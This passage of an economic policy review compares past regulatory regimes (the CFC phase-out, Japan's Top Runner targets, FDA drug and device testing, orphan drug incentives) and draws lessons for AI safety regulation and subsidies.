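The threat of American regulation explains this difference better. In 1986, the environmental manager of DuPont's CFC division and the head of the industry lobby group both believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. After the aerosol ban, DuPont knew what it could lose if the United States acted alone. A treaty would also bind its European competitors, probably on a slower schedule than domestic rules. The EPA wanted a complete phase-out within a decade, while DuPont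 preferred 20 to 30 years. *Du Pont*, a critical account of the company, quotes DuPont's 1987 testimony to Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation".

In the most likely account, the threat of rules in its home market made DuPont drop its opposition, and the prospect of selling substitutes gave it a reason to invest. The findings of 1988 then persuaded it to go further, partly because its managers expected them to lead to stricter rules anyway.

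Once DuPont had committed to substitutes, the ratchet effect no longer gave it a reason to hold back. A stricter limit on CFCs would enlarge the market for its new products, much as a stricter exhaust limit would have helped Engelhard sell catalysts. In 1991 DuPont executives encouraged the EPA to speed up the phase-out. An AI developer would have a similar incentive only if it could sell its safeguards or tests to others.

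### What the phase-out cost

The Montreal Protocol is known for costing much less than people feared. The estimated price of substitutes did fall, from five to ten times the price of CFCs in DuPont's plans to two to three times in the National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992). But manufacturers had estimated two to five times around 1980, so the 1992 estimate was not entirely a surprise.

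Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, compared forecasts of the cost of limiting CFCs with estimates based on actual market prices. Forecasts from May 1986 greatly overstated the cost for the two main CFCs but slightly understated it for CFC-113, a solvent used in electronics. Forecasts from August 1988 seem to have been too low. Resources' *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* concludes that American compliance costs were about what the EPA had estimated.

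Many customers avoided the expensive substitutes. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or changed their processes so that circuit boards no longer needed cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, although chemical companies had expected it to be the hardest CFC to replace. European aerosol makers chose hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than HCFCs. Greenpeace worked with a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer on a hydrocarbon refrigerator, and by 1996 hydrocarbon systems had 90% of the German household market. Much of the innovation in the phase-out therefore came from the customers of the few large companies that made CFCs.

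This reduced DuPont's gains, because electronics had been the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress also adopted an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used substitute at the time. DuPont had warned that even the possibility of restricting HCFCs would discourage investment in them. The warning served DuPont's interests, but a company that develops a product for one rule does risk having a later rule ban it.

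### The dispute over technology-forcing standards

In a 1990 article in the *Annual Survey of American Law*, Alan Miller credited technology-forcing standards for this innovation. He argued that chemical companies and their customers had little reason to look for substitutes without regulation, and that the expectation of rules created a large market for substitutes. He also praised the gradual timetable and the EPA's cooperation with industry.

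Klevorick (1990), in *Technology Forcing*, called this reading "overly rosy". Taxes on CFC emissions, subsidies for reducing them or research grants could have worked as well, and a standard set at the wrong level could have wasted a great deal of money. Klevorick also doubted Miller's other example, the fuel economy standards for American cars, because oil prices had risen during the same period, which made it hard to tell how much the standards had achieved. Cooperation among producers could also weaken competition, especially if it extended to production. In the discussion that followed, the law professor Howard Latin said that most technology-forcing programmes had failed, largely because agencies couldn't set credible targets.

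The evidence supports Miller on the need for regulation. DuPont stopped its research when the threat of rules faded and resumed it when the threat returned. But this doesn't show that the rules had to be standards, and the American phase-out wasn't purely a standard. From 1988 the EPA divided up the permitted production through tradable allowances. Congress added a tax, which the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *CFC Phaseout* puts at $1.37 a pound in 1990, about twice the price of the chemical. DuPont had resumed its research before either policy existed, so the expectation of limits was probably enough to start the work. The tax and the allowances may have had more influence on how quickly customers switched.

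Falkner raises a different objection to crediting the standard. The treaty set the same limits for electronics and refrigeration, but electronics companies moved quickly while refrigerator makers waited for the chemical industry. Companies' decisions also shaped the rules. DuPont's 1988 announcement suggested that a complete phase-out was feasible, which made it easier for governments to agree to one in 1990.

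### Innovative firms and the Stockholm Convention

The Stockholm Convention of 2001 restricts or bans chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things. Moehlecke (2021), in *Global regulatory agreements and corporations*, used the treaty to test whether innovative firms are more likely to welcome such rules, since they can sell replacements for the banned products. The study found that 37 companies mentioned the treaty 216 times in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission from 2001 to the start of 2020. Only 17 of these companies expressed a clear view, with seven treating the treaty as an opportunity and ten as a risk. The table groups these 17 companies by their share of all patents in their industry.

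| Share of the industry's patents | Opportunity | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% | 4 | 0 |
| Less than 10% | 2 | 7 |
| Not available | 1 | 3 |

This is the expected pattern, but the sample is tiny, and choosing the 10% cut-off after seeing the data makes the pattern look stronger. The group includes a bank, an online retailer, Apple and several electricity companies, none of which would normally compete to replace a banned pesticide. The patent counts cover all of a company's inventions, so they may partly measure its size.

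Dow Chemical, one of the clearest supporters, also had a simpler reason for its view. According to its 2003 statement to shareholders, the treaty did not require it to phase out any current product, so it could support the ban without having a substitute to sell.

Moehlecke also found that the patents on the first twelve chemicals banned had expired long before the treaty. Shell's patents on the pesticide aldrin, for instance, ran out in the late 1960s, and American production ended in 1974. Companies may well find it easier to accept a ban on a product that no longer earns them much. But these chemicals were also older, so scientists had had more time to discover the harm they caused.

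## Japan's Top Runner efficiency targets

When American officials set limits on car exhaust and CFCs, they had to predict what producers could achieve. Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in 1999, relies less on prediction. The government finds the most energy-efficient product on the market and requires every producer to reach about the same level a few years later. Kim (2025) counts 32 regulated products, including cars, refrigerators and air conditioners, in *Top Runner Approach for home appliances and equipment in Japan*. The programme concerns energy use rather than safety, but it shows what a regulator can learn by comparing producers.

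Japan already had efficiency standards in the 1980s. According to *Assessment of the Japanese Energy Efficiency Standards Program* (Arakawa and Akimoto, 2015), they achieved little because the government seldom revised them and mostly settled them in negotiations with industry.

### How the government sets a target

The official guide, *Top Runner Program* (2015), describes a procedure that usually takes about a year and a half.

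1. Officials choose a product that sells in large numbers, uses a lot of energy and needs a push to improve.
2. A working group agrees on how to measure efficiency. It also divides the product into categories, such as cars of similar weight, so that large products don't have to match small ones.
3. The group measures the models on the market with the industry's help and finds the most efficient one in each category.
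4. It adds an allowance for the progress it expects.
5. It sets a target year, three to ten years ahead.
6. After the target year, producers and importers report their sales and the efficiency of their models. Each company's average, weighted by sales, must meet the target in each category.

The allowance for progress can be small. The 2010 target for air conditioners under 4 kilowatts was only 3–4% above the best products of 2005, according to IEA's *Japan-Top runner-Room AC,Split AC*.

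Because the target applies to an average, a company can keep selling an inefficient model if it also sells enough efficient ones. Nordqvist knew of no company that had used this option (*The Top Runner policy concept*, 2007). Producers had withdrawn all their substandard models by the target year.

If a company falls well short, the ministry first advises it privately, then publishes the advice, and can finally order it to comply. Kim puts the maximum fine at a million yen, which is trivial for a large manufacturer, so the main sanction is bad publicity. Nordqvist found no reported case of non-compliance, although a few companies that were likely to miss a target left the market instead. Nordqvist attributes the compliance to the industry's willingness to cooperate and doubts that publicity would work as well in Europe. Publicity might also work less well on foreign companies that care little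 about their reputation in Japan.

### Four producers and one

Suppose four companies sell refrigerators of the same size. The regulator expects the most efficient model to use 5% less electricity in five years, so it sets the target at 95% of that model's current use.

| Company | Electricity use now (kWh a year) | Target | Cut required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 285 | 5% |
| B | 360 | 285 | 21% |
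| C | 400 | 285 | 29% |
| D | 440 | 285 | 35% |

B could comply by selling a model that uses 270 kWh to 60% of its customers and a 300 kWh model to the rest, for an average of 282 kWh. If D complains that the target is impossible, the regulator can point to A's refrigerator, which is already close to it.

Now suppose D is the only producer. The most efficient refrigerator on the market uses 440 kWh, and the same method gives a target of 418 kWh. The regulator has no evidence that 300 kWh is possible, and it can't tell whether D is inefficient or has reached the limit of the technology. It could compare D's own models, but D decides which models to sell.

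If A were the only producer, the target would still be 285, so a monopoly does not always lead to a weak target. But the regulator would not know whether 300 was a good result. The average outcome depends on how many of the four companies are in the market.

| Companies in the market | Average of the best result (kWh) | Average target (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 375 | 356 |
| 2 | 337 | 320 |
| 3 | 315 | 299 |
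| 4 | 300 | 285 |

Adding a second company makes the largest difference, and each further one adds less. This calculation leaves out any effect competition has on how hard the companies try.

The official criteria do not require a minimum number of producers. However, the guide tells working groups not to base a target on products such as custom-made goods, models sold below cost to improve a company's image, and technologies with a very small market share and an uncertain future. It also warns that a target is hard to set for a category with only one or two models. According to Nordqvist, the groups may also disregard a product that leads in efficiency because of a proprietary design. Otherwise, the design's owner could control whether its competitors could comply. But with only two or three producers, excluding the leader might remove most of the regulator's information.

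### Why the leader might hold back

Suppose A has developed a refrigerator that uses only 260 kWh. If A sells it before the regulator surveys the market, the target becomes 247 instead of 285, and A must bring its whole range to that level. If A waits until after the survey, the target stays at 285, which A can meet easily. This is the ratchet effect again, but here it works through a published formula.

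Holding back an efficient model is risky if a competitor may have something similar. If B launches a refrigerator that uses 270 kWh, the target will be about 257 kWh anyway, and A will have given up the chance to sell the best product. Suppose each competitor independently has a 30% chance of launching something as good. The chance that A's delay succeeds is then 100% if A is a monopolist, 70% with one competitor, and 34% with three.

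Michaelis and Ziesemer (2015), in *On dynamic standards for energy efficiency in differentiated duopoly*, modelled this temptation with two firms over two periods. The more efficient product in the first period sets the minimum standard for both firms in the second. A strict standard would make the two products more alike and push prices down, so the leader has a reason to hold back. The figures below follow from the paper's equations, assuming that consumers on average take full account of energy costs. Efficiency is measured in points above the cheapest possible design.

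| | No programme | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's efficiency | 87.5 | 50 | 100 |
| Other firm's efficiency | 12.5 | 0 | 50 |
| Leader's market share | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Average efficiency of products sold | 50 | 33 | 67 |

Over the two periods, the programme saves no energy, because the loss in the first period cancels the gain in the second. Consumers still benefit from lower prices. But the model fixes which firm leads, so the leader faces no risk that its competitor will launch something better. The model also omits any allowance for progress.

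Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000) also found, in *Quality Leadership when Regulatory Standards are Forthcoming*, that a leader could weaken a future standard, in their case by committing to a quality level before the regulator acted.

Michaelis and Ziesemer point out that producers of some lighting and display products met their targets much earlier than required. This might mean that the producers had been holding back improvements, or that the working groups had underestimated ordinary progress.

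Air conditioners provide some evidence that companies did not seriously hold back on efficiency. Kubo, Watanabe and Kojima (2016), in *Should Energy Efficiency Be Traded Off for Other Product Attributes?*, studied new models with 2.5 kilowatts of cooling capacity. From October 2003, companies had to average at least 5.27 units of cooling per unit of electricity. Between 2004 and 2007, many new models achieved more than 6.25, about 19% above the required average, even though the government based its next target on the best products of 2005.

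Customer demand may explain why producers revealed how efficient their products could be. Since 2000, labels have shown buyers how each air conditioner compares with the target, and Kubo and colleagues found that buyers responded more to this information than to direct measures of efficiency. An AI developer whose customers don't reward extra safety would have less reason to reveal a better safeguard.

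### How much efficiency improved

Official results compare the actual improvement with what the government expected when it set the target. The first-round figures for appliances come from *Top Runner Program Outcomes* (2006), published by Japan's energy conservation centre (ECCJ), and the others come from Kim.

| Product | Period | Expected gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air conditioners | 1997–2004 | 66.1% | 67.8% |
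| Air conditioners (wall-mounted, up to 4 kW) | 2005–2010 | 22.4% | 16.3% |
| Refrigerators | 1998–2004 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Refrigerators | 2005–2010 | 21.0% | 43.0% |
| Passenger cars | 1995–2010 | 22.8% | 48.8% |

The percentages are not comparable across products. For cars they are gains in kilometres per litre, so a 48.8% gain means about a third less fuel for the same distance. For refrigerators they are cuts in electricity use, which fell from 572 to 326 kWh a year in the second round, according to the energy efficiency website bigEE.

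Refrigerators and cars improved by about twice as much as expected in some rounds. That could mean the programme succeeded, but it also suggests the targets were too easy. The OECD's *Environmental Performance Review of Japan* credits the programme with improving technology, but recommends assessing whether such targets are ambitious enough and whether they can induce breakthroughs.

Arakawa and Akimoto compared how quickly air conditioners improved before, during and after each target period, to separate the programme's effect from ordinary progress.

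| Period | Average improvement per year |
|---|---|
| 1988–1998, before the first target | 0.9% |
| 1999–2004, first target period | 3.4% |
| To 2005, between targets | 0.2% |
| 2006–2010, second target period | 2.6% |
| 2010–2013, after the second target | 0.1% |

The estimate of what would have happened without the Top Runner programme was based mainly on the rate of efficiency improvement before 1999, and also allowed for the technical limits of the components. An earlier cost-benefit study by Kainou had credited the programme with all the improvement.

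The timing is persuasive evidence that the targets had an effect. Kubo and colleagues also found a sudden change in 2003, when the share of new 2.5-kilowatt models above the coming minimum rose from 59% to 83%. Producers may have made some improvements during the target periods that they would otherwise have made later. But efficiency still rose by an average of a little over 2% a year across the busy and quiet years from 1999 to 2013, more than twice the earlier rate. There is no comparison group, so other causes could explain part of the difference.

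The gain also looks smaller in Arakawa and Akimoto's data than in the official results. An improvement of 3.4% a year adds up to roughly 20% over the first target period, compared with the official figure of 67.8% since 1997. Much of the gap probably comes from how efficiency was measured. The official test at the time ran air conditioners under fixed conditions, and regulators later replaced it with one that reflects use over a whole year.

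The average efficiency of air conditioners barely improved after 2010, but the best models kept getting better. Some producers were evidently still investing while others did little more than comply.

### Why air conditioners missed the forecast

In the second round, air conditioners improved less than the government had expected, although Arakawa and Akimoto report that producers met every target. A change in the categories probably explains much of the shortfall. Producers had made air conditioners more efficient mainly by fitting larger heat exchangers, and by 2007 the largest indoor units were about 17% bigger than in 2000. Officials and the industry worried that the units were becoming too big, so in 2006 the government set weaker targets for models with small indoor units. Producers then concentrated their development and sales on those models.

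Kubo and colleagues found no evidence that customers disliked the larger units, so the weaker targets may have been unnecessary. They warn more generally that producers know their customers better than the regulator does and can argue persuasively for a separate category. This would be a particular problem in an industry with few producers. If each AI developer convinced the regulator that its model needed its own category, the regulator would have no competitor in that category to compare it with.

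### What the targets cost

A product on the market shows that its level of efficiency is possible, but not that it is worth the cost for everyone. APEC's *Household Appliances in Japan and the Philippines* makes a similar point about the limits of using the best product as a guide.

Arakawa and Akimoto found no significant increase in air conditioner prices from the first target, but estimated that the second accounted for about 19% of the price. Together, the two targets saved consumers more on electricity than they cost, with a net benefit of 13,700 yen per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. The second target alone had a net cost of 26,800 yen per tonne. The price estimate rests on the assumption that nothing else pushed prices up from 2006, so it is less certain than the fall in the rate of improvement.

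*Why Do Top Runner Energy Efficiency Standard Regulations Result in Large Positive ...* (Kainou, 2007) estimated a net benefit for cars, refrigerators and air conditioners, but costs of around 100,000 yen per tonne for some other products, including personal computers and microwave ovens.

Kainou also explains why carmakers might need a standard even when better fuel economy would save their customers money. A company that spent heavily on fuel economy could lose sales to a competitor that invested in a roomier interior or better handling instead. Fuel economy worsened in the 1990s despite high petrol taxes. A target for every carmaker reduced the risk of investing first. AI developers that compete mainly on capability may face a similar risk when they spend more on safety.

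### Standards without a rival to compare

The European Union's Ecodesign Directive relies more on engineering analysis. Analysts choose a typical product, list ways to improve it, and look for the design that costs the user least in total, including the purchase price and energy bills. They also look at the best products available, but the standard does not depend on them. According to the Japanese guide, the United States also studies costs over a product's life before setting minimum standards, which takes a long time and much coordination with manufacturers.

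This approach can work with a single producer. Suppose D is again the only refrigerator maker, and its product uses 440 kWh a year. Electricity costs 30 yen per kWh and a refrigerator lasts ten years.

| Possible change | Extra cost (yen) | Electricity saved (kWh a year) | Saving over ten years (yen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thicker insulation | 5,000 | 60 | 18,000 |
| Better compressor | 20,000 | 80 | 24,000 |
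| Vacuum panels | 25,000 | 50 | 15,000 |

The first two changes are worthwhile and the third is not, so the regulator sets the standard at 300 kWh. If A had existed, its refrigerator would have shown that 300 kWh was possible. But if D persuades the regulator that a better compressor costs 30,000 yen, the regulator sets it at 380 kWh instead. With no competitor's product to examine, the regulator needs its own engineers or an independent supplier to check the claim.

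A standard therefore needs several competing producers when the regulator relies on their products to learn what is possible, but not when someone else can supply reliable evidence. The producers can be foreign, as long as the regulator can test their products.

If one frontier AI developer's safeguards stopped 95% of a standard set of attacks, a competitor could hardly argue that 95% was impossible, although the regulator would also have to check how many harmless requests each model refused. But if all the developers' safeguards shared a weakness, comparing them would not reveal it, and outside researchers would have to find it by studying the models.

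## Proof of efficacy for new drugs since 1962

Japan's officials compare products that are already on sale, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires evidence before a new drug can be sold. Since 1962, companies have had to prove that the drug is effective as well as safe. This is the best-known mandated evaluation that companies must pass, and it applies to an industry with many producers.

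### What the 1962 amendments added

A 1938 law already required a safety review. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 extended it in four ways.

| | Before 1962 | After 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must show | The drug is safe | The drug is safe and does what the company claims |
| If the FDA misses its deadline | The company may sell the drug | There is no deadline, so the company must wait |
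| Tests on people | Lightly regulated | The company first submits animal results and a plan, and the FDA can change or stop the tests |
| Advertising | Few limits on claims | Only effects established before the FDA, with a summary of side effects |

The law began with Senate hearings in 1959 about companies that sold minor variants of old drugs at high prices with exaggerated claims. It might not have passed without thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, although some doctors had received it for experiments. The main new requirement was proof of efficacy, even though the thalidomide scandal was about safety.

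A drug now usually goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests safety and dosage in a small group, often of healthy volunteers. In phase 2, researchers look for signs that the drug works in patients with the disease. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. The company then submits all its evidence to the FDA.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, cite an estimate that one in three drugs that entered human trials in the 1950s reached the market. Of the drugs for which 15 large companies filed plans for human trials between 1963 and 1967, only 7.1% had won approval by April 1974. The FDA's review time also rose from about seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967.

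### Peltzman's estimate

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) counted new chemical entities, which are drugs with a chemical formula that nobody has sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman assumed that companies want more formulas when the drug market grows, and that each year they close part of the gap between the number they want and the number they have. The data for 1948–62 gave this equation:

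new drugs = constant + 471 × log(prescriptions) + 46 × log(spending on doctors) − 0.67 × drugs already introduced

The first two terms are averages over three years centred two years earlier, because development took about two years. The last coefficient means companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year. The equation explained 80% of the variation before the law. For the years after the law, it predicted an average of 41 new drugs a year, about 25 more than companies introduced. Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

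Fewer new drugs could still be good for patients if the lost drugs were ineffective, so Peltzman weighed the value of the lost drugs, $300–400 million a year, against the money patients no longer wasted on ineffective ones. He also counted the slightly higher prices that resulted from less competition from new drugs. He estimated that the net cost was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on all drug purchases.

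### Three replies

Critics replied that the decline had begun before the law. The number of new drugs peaked at 63 in 1959 and had dropped to 27 by the time Congress acted. Peltzman's equation accounts for almost all of that drop and predicts a recovery afterwards. But it is based on 15 annual observations and about two cycles of growth and decline, which is too little data to rule out that the industry was running short of easy discoveries.

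Another reply was that the drugs that disappeared were mostly marginal. Peltzman checked this against the American Medical Association's drug evaluations, which gave some reason to doubt the value of 16 of the 80 drugs they covered from 1960–62 and 9 of the 94 from 1964–70. If those shares held for the whole of both periods, the number of worthwhile new drugs still fell from about 33 a year to 15. But this check covers only new chemicals, and companies also introduced about 298 other new products a year before the law and 94 after it. These were mostly combinations of existing drugs, which the association strongly criticized. The law may therefore have prevented a good deal of waste that Peltzman's estimate leaves out.

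New drugs also became rarer abroad, which is the strongest evidence against attributing the whole decline to the law. Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, which introduced a safety review in 1963 but didn't require proof of efficacy until 1971. The table, calculated from their figures, shows research spending per new drug discovered and introduced in each country, in millions of 1963 dollars.

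| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 1962–66 | 18.5 | 4.3 |
| 1966–70 | 25.6 | 6.9 |
| 1970–74 | 34.5 | 16.4 |

Between the first period and 1966–70, the cost of a new drug rose about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If American costs would otherwise have risen as much as British costs, American regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. Grabowski and colleagues used more elaborate methods and estimated that regulation multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3 and accounted for more than a third of the total increase.

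This estimate is more believable than Peltzman's, because thalidomide made British doctors and companies cautious too, and any shortage of discoveries would have affected both countries. It may be too low, since British companies that hoped to sell in America had to meet American rules. The sharp rise in British costs after 1970 also fits the regulatory explanation, although only two years of the British data come from before the American law.

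American drug companies' research spending rose severalfold while the number of new drugs fell. Spending was already growing before 1962, so the law doesn't explain the whole increase, but some of the extra money must have paid for the required trials. A mandate can therefore increase investment in testing while reducing the number of products companies develop. An AI developer's testing budget could likewise grow because each test became more expensive.

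### Did testing favour large companies?

A clinical trial costs about the same whether a drug will have a thousand buyers or a million. Peltzman found that drug companies moved towards larger markets after the 1962 law. Important new drugs appeared in categories that averaged 1.8% of all prescriptions before the law and 3.5% afterwards. But Peltzman doubted that the law worked as a disguised cartel.

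Medical devices, which the FDA has regulated since 1976, provide better evidence about company size. High-risk devices usually need clinical evidence, while moderate-risk ones mostly need to show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey that put the average cost of approval at $75 million for high-risk devices and $24 million for moderate-risk ones. When the FDA moved established types of device from the high-risk group to the moderate-risk group, patent filings and applications rose by 140–315% relative to similar devices. Small companies with little regulatory experience increased their innovation most.

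The number of serious injuries and other adverse events didn't rise significantly. When the FDA moved other devices into the lowest-risk group, where companies mostly just register their factories, these events became less common. Rogers attributes this partly to lawsuits, because manufacturers could no longer defend themselves by citing FDA clearance. The decline was mostly among larger companies, which had more to lose in court.

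These results give reason to worry that testing costs hurt small companies, but they concern mature products whose faults engineers already understood, so they don't show that a regulator could safely skip tests for a new technology. Lawsuits are also a poor substitute for testing when the damage could exceed everything the company owns, as it might in an AI disaster.

### When tests create a market

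Testing can also make innovation more profitable. Suppose an effective drug is worth 100 to a patient and an ineffective one is worth nothing. If half of all new drugs are ineffective and patients can't tell which, they will pay at most 50. A company won't develop an effective drug if doing so costs 70. If a trusted test costs another 20 and only effective drugs pass, the company can charge 100 and earn 10.

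Peltzman raised this possibility in a footnote. A private tester might struggle to fill the gap, because patients could learn the results without paying for them and might distrust a tester paid by drug companies. But there was little sign that the 1962 law increased demand for each new drug. An important new drug accounted for about 0.1% of prescriptions both before and after the law. Patients and doctors had apparently been fairly good at abandoning bad drugs, since the 16 drugs the medical association doubted lost an average of 13% of their market share each year.

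Evidence on heart stents, the small mesh tubes that hold arteries open, also supports the argument. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared the United States with the European Union, which required evidence of safety but not of efficacy. From 2004 to 2013, European doctors could choose from an average of 39 stents and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier.

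European hospitals nevertheless benefited from the American tests. While a stent was going through an American trial, its use in Europe rose and became steadier. Stents outside these trials showed neither pattern. Grennan and Town also found almost no learning from ordinary use, probably because nobody systematically linked each stent to patients' later health. They estimated that longer trials would have raised the total benefit to European buyers and producers by 5–8%, and that American requirements were close to the best level.

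The difference from Peltzman's result may depend on what buyers can see for themselves. A doctor can often tell whether a painkiller works, but not whether one stent fails slightly more often than another. Similarly, AI customers can judge whether a model writes good code more easily than they can tell whether it has a rare dangerous fault. A trusted test could help a safer developer win customers who care about that fault. It would help less if the fault harms other people.

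### Why being first can take longer

Mandated testing can also penalise the company that goes first. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first company to enter a new category of medical device spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than later entrants. Earlier studies of drugs had found the opposite. MedWrench's *Two Eminent Reasons to Speed Device Approvals* (2015) quotes Stern's estimate that the device delay cost about $6.7 million, or 7% of the $94 million cost of bringing a typical high-risk device to market.

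Neither the FDA nor the company knew what evidence would be enough, and this was a bigger cause of the delay than the technology's novelty, which explained little of it. Companies first applied to sell drug-coated stents in 2002, but the FDA didn't publish criteria for them until 2008, after it had approved four. Across nine types of device, approval times fell by 6.1 months, or about 40%, after the FDA published guidelines. Some of this could reflect the FDA's growing experience, since it often writes guidelines after handling several applications. But experience alone doesn't seem to have prevented delays. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* gives the example of implantable defibrillators. The FDA had been approving them since 1983, yet modified versions in a new category still faced delays from 1998.

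Small companies are less able to afford the delay. They made up 7–17% of first entrants in new device categories, compared with 36–55% in drugs. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* adds that the delay used up 16–21% of the time a first entrant could expect to have the market to itself.

The first company pays to work out how the test should be done, and its competitors benefit. Unlike the ratchet effect, this problem can arise without the regulator tightening anything. The same could happen under proposals to require government approval before an AI model is released, if regulators hadn't settled their criteria. Publishing the criteria early would help, though very detailed ones would be easier to game.

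Some delays have little to do with testing. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* cites an industry survey in which certification took a median of about 19–22 months after the European Union tightened its device rules. Much of that time went to preliminary checks and issuing the certificate.

### Paying for research on rare diseases

The high fixed cost of trials makes drugs for rare diseases unattractive to develop. Congress responded in 1983 with the Orphan Drug Act, which covers diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. Healthcare Law Insights' *Orphan Drug Act* lists the law's main rewards as grants, a tax credit for 50% of the cost of clinical testing, and seven years of exclusive sales.

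Approvals of new drugs for rare diseases rose from ten in the 1970s to 564 from 1983 to 2019, according to the blog Healthcare Economist. Better science must have contributed to the increase, and the total doesn't separate the effect of the tax credit from that of the exclusive sales.

*Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (Yin, 2008) examined new clinical trials instead. The law produced a lasting increase in trials for the more common rare diseases but had a limited effect for the rarest. A tax credit lowers costs without adding customers. If trials cost 100, a 50% credit reduces the company's cost to 50, which makes a drug worth developing if the company expects to earn 60 from it, but not if it expects to earn 20.

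Congress cut the orphan drug tax credit to 25% in 2017. Yang (2022), in *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction and the Orphan Drug Pipeline*, associates the cut with fewer drugs in development, although a single thesis is weak evidence. Incentives for rare-disease drugs can also go to companies that don't need them. The law professor Sean Tu found that these drugs earn companies almost as much as mainstream drugs, according to Medical Xpress' *Research shows how much pharmaceutical companies are capitalizing on rare drug incentives* (2023).

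### Arbel's case for rewarding AI safety

*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes the Orphan Drug Act as a model for AI. The proposal includes tax credits for safety research and for customers who buy certified systems, preference in government purchasing, and public awards. Arbel regards these rewards as a complement to mandates but gives several reasons to start with the rewards. American politicians are reluctant to restrict AI companies, and nobody yet knows enough about making AI safe to write good rules. Rewards could also strengthen the position of people inside each company who already want to work on safety.

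Some object that AI companies are already rich, but Arbel replies that drug companies were rich too, and the Orphan Drug Act changed what they spent their money on. Rich AI companies may also put too little into safety. OpenAI, for example, promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but, by Arbel's account, provided only 1–2%.

Rewards have a particular advantage when there are few producers. In the earlier example with two firms, the leader hid its safety method because revealing it would have reduced its profit by 44. A reward of 45 would have been enough to persuade it to reveal the method. UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public policy school, also describes a model in which extra resources can improve safety in a market with few AI developers.

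But a tax credit might be too small to change what developers do. Suppose an hour of computing power is worth 3 to a developer when it trains a more capable model and 1 when it is used for safety research. A credit of 0.5 would raise the value of safety research only to 1.5, so the developer would still use the hour for training. Yin's result also suggests that a credit might have little effect, because safety research that brings in no customers resembles a drug for one of the rarest diseases.

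Safety research is also hard to distinguish from capability research. Training a model to follow instructions reliably can make it both safer and more useful. Arbel acknowledges that scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable, but argues that companies have little reason to divert modest safety subsidies to capability research, since they already spend so much on it.

That doesn't address the easier abuse, relabelling existing work. Suppose a developer spends 1,000 on capability research and the government offers a 20% credit for safety research. Another 50 of real safety research would cost it 40 after the credit. Relabelling 200 of its capability research as safety would bring in 40 at almost no cost. Companies that spend more on capability research have more to relabel.

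Broad definitions would make this easier. *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a similar case for a tax incentive. Its detailed proposal lists eight qualifying areas, including data privacy and AI governance, which companies may already have commercial or legal reasons to fund.

*Racing to Safety*, by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, proposes recovering tax benefits from unsafe developers, and Arbel says the proposal also includes audits to check companies' claims. An earlier draft, summarised in Arbel's *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), suggested that tax officials require detailed records and use the industry's benchmarks. But benchmarks that mostly measure capability can't identify safety research. Doron Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed the draft, notes that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel acknowledged this difficulty and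 proposed starting with broad categories and refining them later.

Officials had a much easier problem with the Orphan Drug Act, because they could estimate how many people had a disease and the Act's credit covered the cost of clinical tests. Rare-disease drugs had to pass the same FDA approval process as any others, so the 1962 mandate helped ensure that the subsidised research produced drugs that worked. The Act is therefore better evidence for combining rewards with mandated tests than for rewards alone.

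Arbel's example of Volvo has a similar limitation. The company introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959 and let its competitors use the design, but that didn't make every carmaker adopt it. Federal law didn't require seat belts in new American cars until 1968, and three-point belts took decades to become universal.

Government purchasing may be more promising than a research credit because officials would pay for a safer product and wouldn't need to decide which research qualifies. They would still need a safety test that a model couldn't pass just by being more capable.

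## Economic models of safety rules in AI markets

Carmakers and drug companies mostly sell finished products, but a frontier AI developer also sells access to a general model that other companies adapt, for instance into a travel agency's chatbot. A regulator can therefore test the general model (upstream), the finished product (downstream) or both. Most economic models of this choice, and of races between frontier developers, date from 2025 and 2026. The economic models' results are derived from assumptions rather than from observations of how companies have behaved.

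### When a weak rule lowers safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a four-step game with one general-purpose AI developer (the generalist) and one company that adapts the generalist's product (the specialist).

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
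3. The generalist builds a model with safety level g.
4. The specialist raises safety to a final level s. If either company withdraws, both earn nothing.

Customers pay more for a safer product, and each company's cost rises with the square of the improvement it makes. With every constant set to 1, the profits are

generalist's profit = share × s − g²

specialist's profit = (1 − share) × s − (s − g)²

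Suppose they split the revenue equally. Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives, because any further improvement would cost more than it would earn. The generalist also contributes 0.25, so final safety is 0.50.

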